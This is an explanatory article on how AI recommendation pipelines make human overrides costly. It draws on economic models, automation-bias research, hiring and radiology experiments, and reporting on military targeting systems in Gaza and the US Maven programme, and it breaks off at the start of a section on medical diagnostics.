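# Decision support and decision-making: how AI recommendations become costly to reject

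## What decision support is and when it becomes decision-making

Decision support is any system that informs or advises a person who keeps the formal power to decide. Radiologists use it to read scans, pilots to work through emergencies, and caseworkers to choose which benefit claims to investigate. The person may accept the system's output or depart from it, and departing from it is called rejecting or overriding it.

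The label "decision support" depends on who signs the decision, regardless of how much the signature matters. In a recommendation pipeline, linked software detects cases, ranks them, recommends an action and may draft the reasons for it. If accepting the recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it takes an hour, requires a form and carries some personal risk, the person who signs still has the power to decide but may rarely be able to use it.

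### Formal authority and practical independence

Economists met the same puzzle inside firms, where boards often approve whatever managers put before them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects whose payoffs neither of them knows at first. The superior learns the payoffs with probability E, at a cost in effort g(E) that climbs steeply as E nears certainty. The subordinate learns them with probability e. An informed superior picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. An uninformed one does best to approve what an informed subordinate proposes, because a blind pick could turn out worse. That proposal is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures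 how far the two parties' interests coincide. Her expected payoff is therefore:

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

The subordinate controls the outcome when he is informed and his superior is not. If E is the probability that she is informed and e the probability that he is, this happens with probability (1 − E)·e. Her right to overrule him stays the same throughout, and only her knowledge varies. Overload and urgency both lower E, so a superior with too many matters to handle rubber-stamps his recommendations, which is the right choice given what she knows.

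Most of this model still applies when the superior is an official and the subordinate is a recommendation pipeline. Software has no career to advance, but its developers may have built it to predict one thing, such as money recovered, when the law requires the official to decide another. This mismatch has the same effect as diverging interests. The model's assumption that an informed superior can overrule at no cost fits poorly, because rejecting a recommendation in an office can take effort, time, paperwork and personal risk that accepting it does not. Together these make up the cost of rejection. An official who knows that a recommendation is wrong will then overrule it only if correcting it matters more to her than that cost. Practical independence, the degree to which a person's own reading of a case can change the outcome, thus requires both a chance to form a reading and a cost of rejection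 low enough for the person to act on it.

### One case through the pipeline

In an invented case, a city pays housing benefit to 40,000 households, and an official called Marta reviews suspected fraud. One claimant, Ms Daly, receives benefit as a single adult and does live alone. Nobody in the fraud unit knows that a pipe in her flat leaked for months, or that a former tenant never changed the address on his phone contract.

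In the first stage, detection, the software compares claims with water and phone records overnight and flags 600 households that resemble past cases of an undeclared partner. Marta sees Ms Daly's name with the label "possible second adult". She can accept the flag by opening the case, or reject it by closing the case as unfounded, which requires a code and a written note. The other 39,400 households never appear on her screen, and she can add one only by filing a referral by hand. The label also determines what the case is about before Marta reads any of it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues more generally that authority often begins at this stage, when a system turns need into a predicted cost or risk into a probability.

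The software then ranks the flagged households. Ms Daly scores 87 out of 100, which puts her ninth out of 600. Marta has about sixty cases to clear in an eight-hour day. To accept the software's order, she takes the next case. To depart from it, she has to search for another case by number and explain to her team leader why a higher score waited. The score only measures resemblance to earlier cases and may differ greatly from the actual probability of fraud, but such a high rank looks close to proof.

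Inside the case, Marta finds a recommendation to suspend payment and recover £3,150, above a button marked "Confirm". Accepting takes one click. To continue the payment, she must open a menu, pick a ground from a list, type a justification, attach evidence and send the file to her team leader for a second signature. She would need the repair log as evidence, which the housing department keeps in a separate database.

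A finished letter to Ms Daly and a file note appear below the recommendation, both citing the water use and the phone contract. Marta can accept them by signing, but to reject them she has to write her own from scratch. Because the draft stays on file, she would also be wise to answer it point by point in her note.

Marta can accept all four outputs in perhaps two minutes. Rejecting the last two takes about forty-five, the time she has for five or six other cases. She is free to disagree at every stage, but each stage starts from the output of the one before, so a former tenant's phone contract that first appeared as a data match becomes a reason in a letter. If Marta signs off without ever opening the repair log, the software has determined the outcome.

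### Levels of automation

Engineers have a standard vocabulary for how much of a task a machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one function and barely automated in another. For decision selection, they used a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank in the 1970s.

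| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
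| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it is programmed to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

A system that suggests one action is at level 4, or at level 5 if the click that approves the suggestion also stops the payment and posts the letter. A system that acts unless someone vetoes it is at level 6. The default changes between levels 5 and 6. A default is the option that takes effect, or is easiest to put into effect, if the person does nothing further. If an official does nothing, Ms Daly's benefit continues at level 5 but stops at level 6.

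The scale ranks what the software may do by itself, but it doesn't measure how hard it is for the person to disagree. Marta's tool does its detection and ranking without her, and it is a level 5 system for choosing the action. With sixty files to clear, she can hardly leave one alone, and the easiest way to clear one is to confirm. Suspension is therefore already the default for her, even though level 5 still requires her approval. The drafted letter doesn't fit neatly into the four functions, because it is partly a step in carrying out the decision and partly an argument for making it.

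### Why defaults work

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from organ donation. Johnson and Goldstein reported in 2003 that the percentage of people registered as donors was in the high nineties in countries where people are donors unless they opt out, and only in the tens where they must opt in. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the default, because an opt-out register counts everyone who never thought about the question, and countries differ in other ways too. In a workplace study closer to an ordinary decision, Madrian and Shea found in 2001 that employees were 50% more likely to join a retirement savings plan when their employer enrolled them automatically and let them leave.

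*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, and by about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no choice. The effect varied greatly. It was positive and statistically significant in 46 datasets and not significant in ten, while in the other two the default reduced uptake.

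Researchers usually give three explanations for why people keep defaults: keeping the default takes less effort, people read it as advice from whoever designed the choice, and it sets a reference point, so that leaving it feels like giving something up. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects where a default worked through implied endorsement or the reference point; effort was not among the factors that explained the differences between studies. This is some evidence against the view that effort alone explains the effect, though weaker than it seems. The two choices on a donor form may differ by a single tick, so effort can make little difference there, whereas Marta's differ by some forty minutes. The other two mechanisms also apply to her, since her employer bought the system that makes the recommendation and the finished letter makes suspension look like the settled state of the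 file.

Time pressure may matter as much as design. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports four experiments, and a meta-analysis that added four pilot studies, in which short decision times increased the default's advantage and longer ones left little or no advantage. We can't use these findings to estimate the size of this effect in recommendation pipelines, because the pooled studies compare opt-in with opt-out in areas such as shopping, health and the environment. An official who decides about someone else's rent under a professional duty may behave differently.

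### Automation bias and rational deference

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) traces the idea to a 1992 flight simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

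In 1998 Mosier and colleagues divided the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong cue, as those pilots did. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came, as when an official never looks at a household the software did not flag. Researchers still dispute the cause. Skitka and colleagues argued in 2000 that people use the automated cue to save mental effort, whatever they believe about the machine. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey mainly blamed excessive trust, and they also found that the bias grows when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting the analysis. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 newer studies, adds professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the difficulty of checking an output to the list of influences.

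Jovchevski and colleagues count agreement with a wrong output as automation bias only if contradicting evidence was available to the person. They call the bias weak when someone fails to consult that evidence and strong when someone knows of it and follows the system anyway. Marta shows weak bias if she could easily have opened the repair log but didn't, and strong bias if she read about the leak and suspended the benefit anyway. If the housing department had kept no log, she would have made a mistake without being biased. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. If eight minutes a case leaves Marta no time to check a second database, whoever set the quota is at fault.

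Deference can also be the right policy. Suppose the software is correct in 90 of 100 cases and Marta, working alone, in 80, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 26 cases, and the software will be right in 18 of them. Unless she can tell which 18, the more often she backs herself, the fewer correct decisions she will make. Romeo and Conti call the goal appropriate reliance, which means relying on a system when its information is accurate and not otherwise. Overreliance is accepting recommendations one should reject, and underreliance is rejecting recommendations one should accept.

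Whether deference is rational or biased depends on the evidence about the particular case. If the software has been right in 90 of 100 cases, that record is a good reason for Marta to follow it when she has no information that the software lacked, but a poor one once she has a repair log that explains the water use. It is harder to decide how much effort she should put into looking for such evidence. An office might reasonably skip the log if it takes ten minutes to reach and changes one decision in a thousand, but not if it takes twenty seconds and a wrong suspension would make somebody lose their home. Because Marta spends the time checking and Ms Daly suffers the consequences of an error, a shortcut that makes sense for Marta can still do more harm than good overall.

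### What an agreement rate leaves open

Organisations may cite the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation, as evidence that their staff remain in charge or that their software works, but the same rate can accompany very different reviewing and accuracy. For example, three offices could each handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases and reject 50 recommendations, giving an agreement rate of 95%. In the first, the software is right 950 times and the reviewers, who read every file, reject exactly the 50 errors, so all 1,000 decisions are correct. In the second, the software is equally accurate, but the reviewers confirm out of habit and reject 50 recommendations more or less at random. About 905 decisions are correct, fewer than if the software had decided alone. In the third, the reviewers have the same habits but the software is right only 700 times, and about 680 decisions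 are correct.

The same 95% could therefore come from an office with a good system and attentive reviewers, one with a good system and passive reviewers, or one with a bad system that nobody checks. Examining a single approval does not help much either. Lumbroso (2026) points out in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation, while a person who understands nothing about an output can still approve it. The rate also covers only the cases the software passed on to reviewers, so a household it wrongly passed over never counts as a disagreement. To tell the three offices apart, an auditor would have to know what the reviewers would have decided before seeing the recommendation, and which decisions were right.

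## How detection and ranking settle which cases and options a person sees

If the software never flags a household, the fraud unit has no recommendation to accept or reject. Much of the outcome depends on which cases the software flags, how it orders them, which facts it displays and which responses it offers. These earlier steps limit even a reviewer who has plenty of time and isn't afraid to disagree.

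### Why review cannot find missed cases

Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases, of which 200 involve fraud. Its software flags 300 cases, and 120 of those are real.

| | Fraud | No fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,620 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A perfect reviewer who reads all 300 flagged files will close the 180 false alarms and confirm the 120 real cases. She won't find any of the 80 cases that the software missed, because they aren't on her list. If s is the share of real cases that the software flags, and r is the share of those that the reviewer confirms, then:

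share of fraud found = s × r

Here s is 0.6, so the office finds at most 60% of the fraud, and careless reviewing can only lower that figure.

The office can't see this limit in its own records. Of the software's 300 flags, 120 were correct, a hit rate of 40%, and that rate would be the same whether the software had missed ten cases or a thousand. To estimate the misses, somebody has to examine unflagged cases, and a random sample of 500 would turn up only about four missed cases. If the office later retrains the software on its confirmed cases, the software may just get better at finding the kind of fraud it already finds.

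The filter is still very useful. A reviewer who picked 300 files at random would find about six real cases instead of 120. She would have to read about 121 unflagged files to find one real case, which would take sixteen hours at Marta's eight minutes a file. An office with few staff can reasonably leave those files unread, but then nobody checks the cases the software didn't flag. A missed case of benefit fraud costs public money, while a miss in cancer screening or child protection can mean that someone who needed help never gets it.

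### How a ranked list uses up attention

An office may flag 300 cases but have time to review only 100. If the 100 highest-scoring cases include 60 real ones, the office finds 60 of the original 200. The other 60 real cases on the list go unread, just like the unflagged ones, although the records may show them as awaiting review. Staffing determines how many cases are read, and the scores determine which ones. An official may be free to open case 250, but its low score makes that look like a waste of time.

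For the same reason, reviewers can do little about a biased ranking. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, simulated a résumé filter with three language models. They added names and club memberships that signalled race, used the models to score how closely each résumé matched a job description, and kept the top tenth. Where White and Black candidates competed, White candidates filled about 83% of the top tenth on average. A recruiter who read only those résumés could judge each one fairly and still end up with a mostly White shortlist. An earlier study by Wilson and Caliskan, which *BiasLab* (2026) cites, found that language models screening résumés favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases.

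### Which facts and options appear

A screen that explains a flag tends to show the facts that raised the score. Ms Daly's file, for example, shows her water use but not the repair log. Marta could read the whole screen carefully and still lack the one fact that would change her mind.

The system also limits Marta's options to suspending the payment or continuing it. The sensible response might be to phone Ms Daly and ask about the water, but if the menu has no entry for that, Marta has to do it outside the system while the case stays open and counts against her. Some tools are even more restrictive, such as a UK electronic monitoring tool that only lets staff accept or reject its recommendations.

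Restricting the options can rule out the best response, and it can also change how people compare those that remain. Suppose candidate A has ten years' experience and an average test score, while candidate B has five years and an excellent score. A third candidate, C, has eight years and a poor score, which is worse than A on both counts but more experience than B. C's presence shouldn't affect the choice between A and B, but adding such a candidate tends to make people choose A more often. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova, 2024) notes that earlier research documented the effect among human recruiters, and reports that it also affects language models. Software that compiles a shortlist could therefore tip a recruiter towards one of two strong candidates without recommending either.

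A longer menu may not solve the problem. Ji argues that people can have many options and still choose within terms the system has set. Even if Marta's menu had more entries, they could all be about a second adult, with none about a leaking pipe.

### Target selection in Gaza

Armed forces now use software to detect and rank possible targets. The best-documented dispute concerns two Israeli systems. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests objects to attack, such as buildings, while journalists say Lavender scores people.

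The main public figure for the Gospel's output comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, quoted in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). He said the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 in a day during the May 2021 operation. These figures count proposed targets, and the number of strikes may differ greatly. In June 2024 the military said that the Gospel directs analysts to objects that may be connected to armed groups, and that analysts must investigate each suggestion independently and get an authorised officer's approval.

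Most of what we know about Lavender comes from anonymous testimony. Abraham's (2024) *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and the list of potential targets at one point held as many as 37,000 people. Fortune said it could not verify the claims. CNN's *Israel is using artificial intelligence to help pick bombing targets in Gaza* (2024) reported testimony that officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, before authorising a bombing, and one officer said he had "zero added value as a human".

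At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A shortage of time may not fully explain the speed. The officer quoted in Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) said he handled dozens of targets a day, and three dozen would take him only twelve minutes at that rate. Fortune's summary gives the length of the list and the low importance of most people on it as reasons for the speed, and an officer quoted by Ynetnews gives another, constant pressure to supply more targets.

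The same sources said about one in ten identifications was wrong. According to Ynetnews, the intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found 90% accuracy, and the military then approved extensive use of the system. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Confirming that a target was male would remove only the women among them. The accuracy figure covers only people the software picked out, so, like the fraud office's hit rate, it can't show how many militants the software missed.

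Longer checks would also have needed different evidence. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* reports that Human Rights Watch examined Israeli military publications and found descriptions of methods that could mark someone as a suspected militant because of whom they know, which chats they have joined, or how often they move house or switch phones. Human Rights Watch did not have full access to Lavender's inputs. People who flee bombing also change address and borrow phones, so a reviewer who saw only the pattern could easily mistake displacement for evasion.

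The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it could attack. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. But OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (December 2023) had already reported the military's claim that the Gospel helped it identify enemy combatants and equipment, and reduced civilian casualties. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "identify" means something different in each.

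They also disagree about whether general rules settled part of each decision in advance. Two of the anonymous sources alleged that early rules allowed attacks that would probably kill 15 or 20 civilians when the target was a junior operative. If so, an officer who expected ten civilian deaths had little left to decide. The IDF says that its procedures require it to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, and that it does not make these assessments for whole categories of targets.

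Both sides therefore agree that some such tool exists and that a person must approve each target. The 20 seconds, the 37,000 names and the error rate come from anonymous testimony. Both sides could be telling the truth, because the IDF mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully assess the claims without access to the systems. Records of how long analysts spent on each file, what they opened and how many names they struck off would resolve much of the dispute.

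Later reporting describes how targets were found and how deaths were recorded. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises interviews that Haaretz published in October 2026. One veteran described reservists with no intelligence experience who searched for low-ranking targets and marked anyone displaying Hamas symbols on Facebook. Because people did this searching, his account suggests that the demand for targets lowered standards even without software. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, summarises a +972 report that the military recorded as terrorists all the people it killed after an algorithm had flagged them. TRT Haber's coverage is openly hostile to Israel, so its summary needs caution. If the claim is true, the false alarms that reviewers let through would later count as correct identifications.

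### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main system of this kind grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) describes the Maven Smart System as a single interface where users identify targets, weigh response options and track outcomes. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September 2026 that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems. Merging them makes analysts less likely to miss information because nobody opened the right system, but it may also leave fewer independent places to notice a contradiction. In Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the programme, says that every US combatant command uses Maven and that it supports operations against Iran.

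Manson also says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that Maven draws on more than 179 data feeds and could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and about 5,000 afterwards. She described an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but came to click "accept, accept, accept" with little view of why the software had flagged each target. This is a second-hand account of one person's experience, and Manson's figures measure processing capacity, not how long a review takes. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of 5,000 targets would take about 833 hours a day, or the full shifts of more than a hundred people.

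The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call. Palantir, which builds the system, likewise says that people select and approve every target, as Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026) reported. Neither statement specifies how much a commander can check. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 worried about this, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

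Detection can create a decision that nobody would otherwise have faced, as a 2019 strike in Syria shows. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the night US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha. While most surveillance was pointed at the compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The commander was free to hold fire, but without the detection he would not have had to decide whether to attack the vehicle. If it had carried fighters, the same detection might have saved American lives,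 which is why armies want such systems.

Shabibi also reports that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. This is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes that used its algorithms remains classified and the campaign may have changed in other ways.

### A hiring experiment with every candidate in view

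In all these cases it is hard to separate the effect of the software's suggestions from the effect of what it hides. An experiment by Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington isolates the effect of suggestions, because participants could see every candidate. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online platform and got usable data from 528, covering 1,526 screening decisions for 16 occupations.

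In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers had matched these four for quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and they discarded any round in which a participant picked him. In the remaining rounds, participants therefore had to choose two candidates from one pair and one from the other, which showed whom they favoured.

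Each participant completed one round without AI and three with simulated AI suggestions. Neutral suggestions included one White and one non-White candidate. Moderately biased suggestions favoured either White or non-White candidates, for both well-paid and badly paid jobs, about as often as the language models in the résumé simulation had favoured White candidates. Severely biased suggestions included both candidates from one group and none from the other. They either matched American stereotypes, favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs and non-White candidates for badly paid ones, or reversed them. The table gives the percentage of AI suggestions that favoured White candidates, followed by the model-estimated percentage of human choices that did.

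| AI suggestions | Well-paid jobs: AI / people | Badly paid jobs: AI / people |
|---|---|---|
| None | – / 49 | – / 41 |
| Neutral | 50 / 49 | 50 / 54 |
| Moderate, favouring White candidates | 74 / 75 | 77 / 70 |
| Moderate, favouring non-White candidates | 26 / 25 | 24 / 23 |
| Severe, matching stereotypes | 100 / 90 | 0 / 14 |
| Severe, reversing stereotypes | 0 / 9 | 100 / 85 |

People followed the severe bias in 85% to 91% of their choices, whichever group it favoured. Under moderate bias, their overall rates did not differ significantly from the AI's, but similar averages don't prove that people followed each suggestion. The evidence for moderate bias is also weaker because, when Wilson and colleagues compared each biased condition with the neutral one and the one without AI, three of the eight comparisons for moderate bias were not statistically significant, while all eight for severe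 bias were.

The design probably makes people look more compliant than they would be in a real office. The four main candidates were about equally good, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one, and a suggestion could break a tie. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and no real job depended on their choice. The round without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected comparisons with it, but not comparisons with the neutral suggestions, which came in random order. On the other hand, participants followed the suggestions even though they could reject them without filling in a form or persuading a manager.

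Thinking little of the AI's suggestions gave people only limited protection against its bias. In an exploratory analysis, participants who called the suggestions poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI was severely biased against those candidates than when there was no AI. Among participants who said the suggestions were unimportant to their decisions, choices shifted by 4% on average when severe bias matched stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it reversed them. Wilson and colleagues suspect that bias is easier to recognise when it matches a familiar stereotype, so people who had learned to watch for it may have missed bias in the opposite direction.

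## How seeing a recommendation reduces independent checking

Participants in the hiring experiment could read every résumé, yet mostly followed the AI's suggestions, even severely biased ones. The experiment doesn't show why. A recommendation may lead people to settle for weaker evidence, or it may make examining the evidence seem like a waste of effort. The remedy depends on which is happening. More time per file would help an official who skips the repair log because she is busy, but it would do little for one who reads the log and is too easily convinced.

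### How much evidence a person demands

Accuracy depends on how well a person can tell one kind of case from another, called sensitivity (d′), and on how much evidence she requires before she says yes, called the decision threshold or criterion. Psychologists commonly use signal detection theory to measure the two separately.

In Marta's work, call a household with an undeclared partner a match and any other household a non-match, and imagine that she condenses everything in a file into a single number. Non-matches average 0 and matches average 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The groups overlap because some innocent households look suspicious, as Ms Daly's does with its leaking pipe, and some guilty ones look ordinary. Marta suspends payment whenever the number exceeds her threshold. If she reads equal numbers of matches and non-matches, her results at two thresholds are:

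| Threshold | Non-matches she wrongly suspends | Matches she misses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 31% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 16% | 77% |

Her sensitivity, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, is 1.5 in both rows, so she reads files as well as before. An auditor who tracked only her accuracy would notice no change, but honest claimants now lose their benefit about twice as often.

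Accuracy stays level here only because matches and non-matches are equally common. In the office described earlier, 120 of the 300 flagged households had committed fraud and 180 had not. The same shift would raise wrongful suspensions from about 29 to 56 and cut missed frauds from about 37 to 19, so total errors would rise from 66 to 75.

Researchers can't observe the number in someone's head, so they infer both quantities from the hit rate H, the share of matches a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of non-matches she accepts:

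d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 16% becomes about −1 and 84% becomes about +1. The criterion c is zero when a person favors neither yes nor no, positive when she demands strong evidence before saying yes, and negative when weak evidence is enough. Marta's c falls from 0.25 to −0.25.

Lowering the threshold can be the right response to a recommendation. If software that is correct 70% of the time reports a match, a match is more likely before Marta opens the file, and she can reasonably require less evidence from it. With equal numbers of each kind of case, her best threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.19 when the software reports a match and rises to about 1.3 when it reports a non-match. But this calculation assumes that the software's errors are unrelated to the evidence in the file, which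 is often untrue in a recommendation pipeline. The software flagged Ms Daly because of her water use and a phone contract, and Marta then finds the same two facts on her screen. If she lowers her threshold because of the flag and also treats those facts as confirmation, she counts them twice.

### Support without a recommendation

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested whether recommendations shift the threshold in practice. They compared recommendations with hypothesis-driven support, which gives people tools for exploring the evidence and alternative interpretations but doesn't tell them what to conclude. A forensic analyst using such a system could examine ambiguities in the data without the software naming a suspect.

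The researchers recruited 320 people in Britain online and kept 290 after exclusions. Each participant saw sets of 16 words, some of them chosen to mislead, and judged whether a given theme was present. They completed ten trials with feedback as training and ten without. GPT-4 had generated the AI's output in advance, and the researchers calibrated it to be right 70% of the time. They randomly assigned participants to five groups, which saw the same puzzles but got different kinds of help.

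| Help | Change in criterion c, compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Exploration tools without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

All three groups that saw a recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme than the group without AI, including the group that also had exploration tools. This suggests that showing a recommendation at all lowered the threshold for accepting a theme. The threshold also fell between training and testing in the groups that saw a recommendation alone or with an explanation, but not in the hypothesis-driven group or the group without AI. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the five groups.

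The advantage of hypothesis-driven support is less clear from the experiment. The gap between the hypothesis-driven and recommendation-only groups is 0.10, about the same as the nonsignificant gap of 0.09 between hypothesis-driven support and no help. Benk and Miller's main comparisons are all with the no-help group, so they don't establish that the two kinds of support differ from each other. Their statistical model started from a criterion of 1.16, which is very cautious. If that is close to the typical value without AI, people who saw recommendations were still reluctant to say yes, only less so. Hypothesis-driven support was also slower, at 48.5 seconds per decision against 28.9 for a plain recommendation. An office that cared only about accuracy and speed would choose the recommendation, but one that cared most about avoiding false accusations might not.

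Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge had no effect on their threshold. These "experts" were members of the public who happened to know more, and nobody's job or reputation was at stake. The conclusion also goes a little further than the result, because showing that knowledgeable people are equally susceptible would require comparing how far a recommendation moved their thresholds with how far it moved everyone else's.

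The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that provides better evidence about professionals. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each in a standard category for how suspicious it looked, after seeing a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The shares were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

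Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The researchers simulated the AI and chose how often it was wrong, so these figures don't show how often a real product would mislead a hospital's staff. They also don't show whether the radiologists examined the images and found the wrong category convincing, or looked less closely once they had an answer.

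### When checking isn't worth the effort

Someone who knows that she is more accurate than the software may still have a reason to accept its answer. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive this from a simple model of a person who either accepts a recommendation or ignores it and solves the case alone. The model uses five quantities:

- P_AI is the probability that the recommendation is correct.
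- P_H is the probability that the person is correct if she solves the case alone.
- γ is her reward for a correct decision.
- β is her penalty for a wrong one.
- λ is what solving the case costs her in time and mental effort.

If she accepts, she earns γ with probability P_AI and loses β otherwise. If she solves the case, she earns γ with probability P_H and loses β otherwise, but she pays λ either way. Accepting is at least as good for her when:

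P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β ≥ P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ

Both sides contain −β, which cancels out. This leaves P_AI·(γ + β) ≥ P_H·(γ + β) − λ, and dividing by γ + β gives:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The last term is how much less accurate than the person the software can be and still be worth accepting, because accepting saves effort. If λ is 1 and γ + β is 10, this margin is 0.1, so a person who would be right 85% of the time accepts any system that is right at least 75% of the time. With a system that is right 76% of the time, she makes 240 errors over 1,000 cases instead of 150. She loses 0.9 points per case through lower accuracy but saves 1 point of effort, so accepting leaves her slightly better off.

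She can make this choice without any false beliefs about the software. Better training or a clearer display of the system's accuracy would change it only if it also made the case easier to solve. The discount shrinks when little effort is needed or the stakes are high, and disappears only when λ is zero. In line with the model, people relied on the AI less when Holstein and colleagues paid them a bonus for correct answers they worked out alone.

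In the model, γ and β are the decision-maker's stakes, which may be far smaller than the claimant's. If the combined stakes for everyone affected were 100 instead of 10, the discount would be only 0.01, and solving the case alone would be worthwhile unless the software was right at least 84% of the time. Holstein and colleagues accept that workers in low-stakes settings may reasonably trade a little accuracy for less effort.

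The effort cost λ covers only working out an answer. Marta also faces a cost of rejection, but only if her answer differs from the software's. Suppose that the forms and signatures for a rejection take away another 5 points, that she is right 85% of the time, and that her errors and the software's are independent. If the software were right only half the time, checking the case herself would gain her 3.5 points in accuracy. She would also lose 3.5 points on average, 1 for the effort and 2.5 for rejections, because she would disagree with the software in half of cases. She would have no personal reason to check the case rather than accept the recommendation, even with software this unreliable.

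The model makes the simplifying assumption that the software's confidence scores are calibrated, so recommendations marked 76% certain are correct 76% of the time. It also assumes that the person is rational and knows her own accuracy and the effort a case will take, although she may only discover both by starting work. Her only choices in the model are to accept the recommendation or solve the case alone. A real reviewer can also check part of the case, such as by opening just the repair log, which may catch many errors with little effort. She can also combine her own evidence with the software's and sometimes do better than either would alone. The model therefore shows why a sensible person may skip a full check, but not how much checking people do in a real office.

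### Heart sounds and a failing system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a reliable system stops working. The 48 participants, who were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors and 11 more experienced physicians, classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI.

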